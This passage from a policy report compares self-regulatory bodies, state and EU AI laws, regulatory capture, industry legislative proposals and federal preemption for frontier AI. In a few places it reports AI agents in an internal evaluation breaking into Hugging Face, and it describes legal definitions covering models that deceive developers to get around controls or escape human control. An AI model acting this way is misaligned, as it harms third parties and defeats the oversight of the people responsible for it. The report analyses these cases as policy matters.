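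The limit is harder to respect when an SRO has to act quickly. An SRO that discovered a dangerous release would want to suspend the model that day, but the appeals court's doubts about FINRA's fast-track expulsions in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* suggest that the supervising agency might have to review the suspension first. A developer whose main product was suspended could sue on that ground. It might lose, since suspending one model is milder than ending a business, but the lawsuit would take time. The law may also change. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's power to impose fines through its own disciplinary procedure.

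Cato concludes that an AI body copied from FINRA would not stay private for long. It would exercise public power without enough accountability if supervision were loose, but tight supervision would bring the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Companies and courts would demand tight supervision because the body's decisions could keep a product worth billions off the market. The SEC's control over stockbrokers' self-regulation grew in much the same way over the decades.

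This is a serious problem for Thomas's promise of speed, but less so for critics such as Wheeler, who want public institutions in charge and might welcome the drift. FINRA still does most of the daily work of overseeing brokers, so a private body can lose much of its independence and remain useful.

Cato would instead create several specialised private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows the field. One for biological risk might answer to the Department of Health and Human Services, and another for cyberattacks to the government's cybersecurity agency. The private bodies would run tests and recommend repairs. The agency would either decide itself whether to block a model or promptly review a private body's decision to block one before it took effect.

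In the example, the health department would have to decide within a fixed period whether to block the model. Congress would also have to decide whether the developer could release it with interim safeguards during an appeal. Allowing that would make little sense if the dispute was about whether those safeguards worked.

A general-purpose model would also have to satisfy several bodies, and no existing agency is the obvious choice to oversee the risk that AI agents escape human control. Cato would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation settle common questions, such as which models count as frontier models. That centre would need more stability than it had in July 2026, when its director resigned after about three months.

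The other designs carry different degrees of constitutional risk. Hadfield's private regulators would write requirements that developers had to meet, without an agency approving each one, so a developer might challenge them as unconstitutional. Her design would be easier to defend because developers could switch regulators, and the government would set the outcomes and impose the penalties. Ball's scheme and SB 813 are safer because they are voluntary, but for the same reason they could not stop the developer in the example.

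### Agreements between competitors

Good intentions are a weak defence against the antitrust claims that Gavoor fears. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. A developer may decide on its own to hold back a dangerous model, but if four developers agreed to hold back all such models for six months, their customers could claim that they had illegally restricted competition. Sharing a test is less risky, especially if each company can decide for itself how to use its results.

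Antitrust law therefore poses the most risk to the kind of agreement the two-developer game calls for, in which each company holds back because the other has promised to. Hassabis wants his standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, but his essay does not discuss antitrust. If the body coordinated one during the voluntary stage, without legislation, its members would be taking a considerable legal risk.

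Thomas would have Congress solve the antitrust problem by writing the SRO into a statute, as it did for securities. FINRA can set common standards for rival brokers without exposing them to antitrust claims because Congress authorised it to do so. Congress could limit the AI exemption to safety rules the agency had approved, so that private agreements on prices would remain illegal. This limit would meet part of Teachout's objection that AI companies want an antitrust exemption for their own benefit.

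A regulatory market needs less protection from antitrust law because each developer deals separately with its own regulator. Ball suggests that private bodies could pass safety information between developers that are afraid to share it directly. An intermediary helps only if it controls what it passes on, since competitors can collude through a third party. SB 813 puts engineers from competing companies into working groups but contains no antitrust exemption. The groups advise a state agency on standards and on criteria for auditors, which carries much less antitrust risk than discussing when to release a model.

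### Which objections remain

Hartzog and colleagues' main complaint is that companies face no consequences when they break their own rules. Thomas's SRO and Hadfield's regulatory market would meet this complaint if the penalties were larger than the gain from an early release. Ball's scheme only partly meets it, because a developer that breaks the rules loses a benefit and returns to the ordinary law. SB 813 does not address it.

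Hadfield best answers the question of who may decide how much risk is acceptable, because under her plan elected governments would set the outcomes. She criticises existing arrangements for a "democratic deficit" because they leave that decision to companies and industry-led standards bodies. Under Thomas's plan the SRO would draft the biological threshold and the agency could reject it, so companies would still decide which threshold the agency considers. Ball's commission would examine whether a private body was technically competent but would have no broad power to make rules, so critics who share Wheeler's view would have good reason to reject that arrangement.

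Teachout would probably like Ball's plan least, because it removes some of the lawsuits she relies on. A single SRO would also worry her, since companies that captured it would control the whole system. She would object less to SB 813, which still allows lawsuits and creates no powerful new regulator, even though it does almost nothing to stop a dangerous release.

Calo's worry about delay applies most clearly to Hassabis's proposal, because a voluntary stage with no end date could give legislators another reason to wait. Congress may not act soon in any case, because the shape of its AI legislation was still unclear on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A compulsory version would bind foreign companies that wanted American customers, but Kahn points out that even this would not reach a model that a foreign government built for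 its own military.

The timing of the checks is a problem at home too. Hassabis's review would begin at most 30 days before release, and the example in Thomas's article also starts with a developer preparing to deploy a model. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation, and the model mainly responsible was a research model. Ball handles this better because he wants to regulate companies rather than individual models. His auditors could examine how a developer secures its tests and what it does with models it never sells, but only if the developer had invited them in.

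## Do binding laws do better, and can industry shape them too?

A statute binds even developers that would never agree to an audit voluntarily, and no developer can withdraw from it when a competitor gets ahead. But legislators can write vague duties, set trivial fines, or leave enforcement to an understaffed office. The companies they plan to regulate also lobby them while they draft the law.

### What developers must do

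Four laws matter most to frontier developers. The dates for the state laws are those given by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

| Law | Start | Main duties of the largest developers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents | The state's emergency office receives incident reports, and the attorney general can sue |
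| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent compliance audit every year | An auditor whom the developer hires |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, secure models against theft, report serious incidents | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test a model itself |

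The laws don't cover the same companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's rules, finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope. The EU presumes that its strictest duties apply to any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company with a powerful model could therefore face the EU's full rules and be exempt from most of California's.

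The penalties differ much more. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion.

In the two-developer game, a penalty works only if it exceeds what a developer gains by releasing early. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). California's $1 million fine is less than a millionth of that, too small to deter such a company by itself, although a public finding that the company broke the law could help other people sue it. The European fine is large enough to matter. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict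 or withdraw a model, whereas SB 53 gives no official the power to block a release.

### Promises that became duties

SB 53's main duty, to publish a safety framework, began as a voluntary practice at Anthropic and other developers. Dario Amodei had argued for this kind of law in 2025. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he reasoned that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already disclosed their safety policies, but their incentive to do so might weaken as models became more powerful.

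SB 53 also lets California fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework, which answers part of Hartzog and colleagues' complaint about promises without sanctions. But the developer still decides what the framework contains. It can weaken its rules, though it must publish any materially changed version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

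A developer can also choose which of its documents the state may enforce. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and use another "for real". The reason may be innocent, since a lawyer would want the enforceable text to be precise and separate from the company's wider ambitions. Even so, breaking a promise found only in the Responsible Scaling Policy carries no SB 53 penalty.

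Incident reporting has a larger gap. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody and were taking part in a test of hacking ability, so OpenAI could plausibly have argued that California's law did not require a report. Even when the law requires a report, the developer must send it to state officials, not the victim, so this requirement would not have warned Services Australia any earlier.

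The EU's AI Act is binding, but the code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with it is voluntary. The Commission published the code in July 2025 after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act, so it has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

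### Enforcement so far

Neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined a frontier developer under these rules. The Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models for only four months, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Developers' duties under the New York and Illinois laws have not begun.

California has instead relied on older law. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach and then subpoenaed OpenAI about other incidents. He stressed that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks during testing as well as after release, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit relies on public nuisance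 law and a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a judge agreed, Florida would impose a stricter condition than SB 53 does, even though it has no frontier AI statute.

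The absence of fines doesn't show that the statutes have failed. Developers may be complying, or officials may not have had time to find and prove a breach. California is also still deciding how its law will work in practice. Ziosi and a dozen colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, that the state's choices now will affect AI governance well beyond California. Developers will learn from what the attorney general accepts whether a safety framework must be a detailed plan or can be a few pages of generalities.

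### What counts as capture

A law that companies influenced can still serve the public. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define regulatory capture as industry influence on policymakers that causes a policy outcome against the public interest, so a good law that companies helped to write is not capture. The researchers think that some industry participation is inevitable and even desirable, because officials need technical expertise.

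Under this definition, capture can make rules stricter or weaker. In economist George Stigler's classic theory, established companies support strict rules, such as licences, because these keep newcomers out. Companies can also capture policy by weakening rules or preventing them altogether. Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried mainly about weak or missing regulation, and about rules that overemphasise some goals at the expense of others.

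The researchers interviewed 17 experts on AI policy from universities, government and civil society, and identified 15 ways in which industry can influence policy. Experts mentioned these four most often:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others, or supply the default standards and measurements | 15 of 17 |
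| Advocacy | Companies and trade associations lobby legislators directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence which research gets done and which researchers become prominent | 10 |
| Information management | Companies decide what officials learn about their systems | 9 |

Benkler warned in 2019 about most of the channels in this table. But the counts show only how many interviewees raised a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it changes a law. Only seventeen people were interviewed, and none came from industry. An AI company would probably describe much of what the experts called agenda-setting as explaining its technology to officials who don't understand it. The interviews are most useful as a list of places to look for industry influence, and they suggest that counting lobbyists would miss much of it. Wei and colleagues also cite a finding that the number of US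 lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry organisations hired 85% of them.

### Laws that changed after companies objected

The EU's delay of its high-risk rules is hard to classify under this definition. The rules cover AI used in fields such as hiring, credit and education, where most of the harms Benkler wrote about occur. The main duties were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2025, more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, publicly asked for a two-year pause. Days before the August 2026 deadline, the EU amended the Act to move the duties to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

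The companies got much of what they wanted. But the technical standards they needed to know how to comply were also late, and a law protects few people if nobody knows how to obey it. Whether the delay is capture depends on whether the EU would have granted it without the lobbying, and on whether better standards will be worth more than a year of lost protection.

In Colorado, the pressure came partly from the federal government. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court. Before any judge ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

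Industry lobbying also fails sometimes. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

By 2026 the leading developers were asking for regulation. OpenAI set out a plan for federal legislation in June and called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the June plan described federal preemption, in which national law displaces state law, far more fully than the tests, the danger thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress enacted the plan as written, OpenAI would immediately be free of the state laws,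 but officials would still have to create most of what was meant to replace them.

In June, Amodei asked Congress to go beyond President Trump's executive order and require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that commercial incentives can cause "a race to the bottom" and that work on preventing risks needs time to catch up with the models. He also acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture.

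His most detailed outline is Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. It has five elements:

1. Developers assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, and not only before release.
2. Government agencies, or private bodies that they license, test models, and government can block one that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access like that of employees.
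4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement.
5. Developers must meet set safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study the model before it influenced its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

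In the passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wanted states to remain largely free to pass stricter laws and opposed weakening developers' liability for harm.

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had been circulating a different kind of draft bill. Politico obtained the text, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* summarises it.

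| | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|
| When can government block a model? | If it poses a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people | If it poses an unacceptable risk |
| Who decides? | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Government, through a defined administrative process |
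| Who tests? | Registered evaluators whom developers can pay directly | Government agencies or bodies that they license |
| What happens to state laws? | Federal law overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | States can mostly go further |

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the draft. A spokesperson said the draft would let the federal government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong law.

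The requirement that the danger be imminent would probably have been the largest obstacle to using it. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen may be very dangerous even if no one can show that an attack is about to happen. By the time officials had evidence of a plot, the criminals would already have got what they needed from the model.

Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, at first called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, although weaker than the FRONTIER Act in the House. He was much harsher by 30 November, in a statement reproduced by Common Dreams. He praised Amodei's new essay but said that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had ever supported, and that it did none of the sensible things the essay described. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws. Anthropic has since promised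 to rewrite parts of the draft.

### Does a proposal bind its author?

Critics accuse Amodei of both kinds of capture that Wei and colleagues distinguish. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams let established developers shape the rules and keep out new competitors. Hot Air also objects that evaluators would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, fear instead that the rules would be too weak, and that companies would continue to act dangerously with "a stamp of approval".

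One way to judge such charges is to ask whether a proposal would bind its author more than rivals. The waiting period is a mixed case. It would burden Anthropic, which would have to wait 46 to 76 days longer than it does now. But an equal delay for everyone suits whoever is leading, because a company 60 days ahead of a competitor stays 60 days ahead if both wait 75 days. Anthropic had also just postponed its next model's training and paused general releases of new frontier models, while Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so a law passed then would have slowed Google more.

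This doesn't make Amodei insincere. As in the two-developer game, a careful company can sincerely want its rivals bound too, yet comparing costs will always make it look self-interested. A carmaker that already fitted seat belts could ask the government to require them for the same reason. A better test is whether the law would still restrain its author if they later wanted to behave worse.

By that test, the November outline does fairly well. The government could block a model that Anthropic wanted to train, embedded evaluators would see what the company did, and victims could sue it even if it had followed the rules. The October draft does badly, because it would have removed Anthropic's duties under state law and set a high bar for intervention. It came four months after the government had forced Anthropic to suspend a model, and it would have stopped any other federal official from halting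 one without going through the courts. OpenAI's June plan has a similar weakness, because it specified the relief from state law more clearly than the new duties.

The charge about newcomers is weakest where a rule exempts them. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, so a company that builds video tools on someone else's model would have no duties under it. The charge would be stronger if Congress left the threshold fixed while computing power got cheaper, because the law would then cover more small companies each year.

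A proposal can pass this test and still be inadequate. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, thinks Amodei's waiting periods would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and to pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

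Publishing an essay is also easier than supporting a bill. As a check, Bullock has proposed that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic state publicly whether it supports it.

### One national rule or many

The federal bills are most likely to succeed or fail over preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states impose stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline only if the federal law were a floor.

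The industry's case for a ceiling is about cost and consistency. Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that some state laws make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. He said such inconsistencies hurt small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, but this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Few resemble SB 53, so the count is better evidence of the burden on companies that use AI in many states than of the burden on frontier developers.

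Alan Butler, EPIC's director, replied on the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Companies would then have a common standard, and courts could settle direct conflicts between state and federal law in the usual way. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, accepts preemption of state law only for the specific functions that a strong federal law takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks, and rejects any immunity for companies that comply.

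The argument has moved towards a floor over the past eighteen months:

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and cut some broadband money for states with "onerous" ones |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft | Three-year freeze |
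| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Bars new state duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Overrides state AI laws |
| November 2026 | Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Stricter state laws survive |

Of these, the Senate draft would give the federal government the most power. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would combine preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and authority to block unsafe models. It offers the states more than the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed their laws without replacing them.

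A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states protested against the three-year freeze. One of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, told the December panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI". The pacing problem, usually an argument for letting industry lead, here supports the states, because a freeze would stop them from responding to models released in the meantime.

None of these bills has become law, and any not passed by 3 January will lapse with the old Congress. The FRONTIER Act is the closest to a working text. Its requirements increase with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's Democratic cosponsor, Lori Trahan, has outlined the change to a floor and may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would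 also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders are already resisting a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

### Presidential regulation

Without a statute, the executive branch has acted case by case. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security risks, used export controls, which govern the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

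The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation". According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, they consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute or ordinary agency work. The June suspension illustrates all three complaints. Outsiders had no agreed standard for judging whether the models were dangerous enough to suspend, or what had improved enough to justify releasing them three weeks later. Congress had not decided that export controls should serve this purpose. Another president, or the same one after a change of mind, could treat an identical model differently.

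The suspension also shows that the government can stop a frontier model quickly, which no state statute in force allows. Critics of self-regulation might welcome that power, but a company on bad terms with the White House can't be sure that officials will judge its models by the same standard as a competitor's. The administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. A developer that fears arbitrary treatment has a reason to please the president, whether or not doing so makes its models safer.

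Informal pressure can block rules as well as impose them. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it passed a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill. The bill died in the Senate. Companies can also lobby the White House informally. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. By contrast, a company that wants to influence a formal rule usually has to file comments that others can read and answer.

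### The case for a new agency

Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart think each of these measures, including the state laws, adds to a deeper problem they call "regulatory debt", which government builds up when it applies laws written for other industries and purposes to new technology. They adapt the term from "technical debt", which programmers use for quick fixes that make software harder to change later. Their main example is Congress's privacy laws. Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974 but applied it only to federal agencies. In 1988, Congress protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. When the internet became commercial in the 1990s, there was no general privacy law, so the FTC had to rely on its older power over deception.

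They want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect data. They combine these tasks because, they argue, AI developers depend on markets that Congress never regulated properly, such as cloud computing, search and the trade in personal data. A law aimed at a few frontier companies would not regulate those markets. The proposal also differs from a supervised self-regulatory organisation such as FINRA. In their view, FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of securities law under an established agency, and AI has no comparable law or agency.

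An agency with a permanent staff that could test models would rely less on what developers chose to tell it. That would weaken the channel of industry influence that Wei and colleagues call information management. They too recommend building technical capacity in government, along with independent review of rules and official advocates for the public. The agency could also publish its standards and reasons, which the Commerce Department did not have to do when it negotiated with Anthropic in June.

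But lobbyists can focus their efforts on a single regulator, which is why Teachout prefers to rely on many enforcers and existing law. A regulator with two mandates might fulfil only one, which Wei and colleagues list among the possible outcomes of capture. An agency told both to encourage competition and to restrain dangerous models would face a conflict whenever a newcomer wanted to release a dangerous model. The president might also dismiss the regulator's leaders, as he did the FTC's Democratic commissioners.

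The other difficulty is time, because an agency needs a statute, money, staff and rules before it can examine its first model, and the companies expect several new generations of models before then. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier developers "may be necessary today", but ask that any such law also begin to repair the wider system. Congress could pass something like the revised FRONTIER Act first and build the agency afterwards, although the history of American privacy law suggests that legislators who have passed a narrow fix often don't return to pass a broader one.
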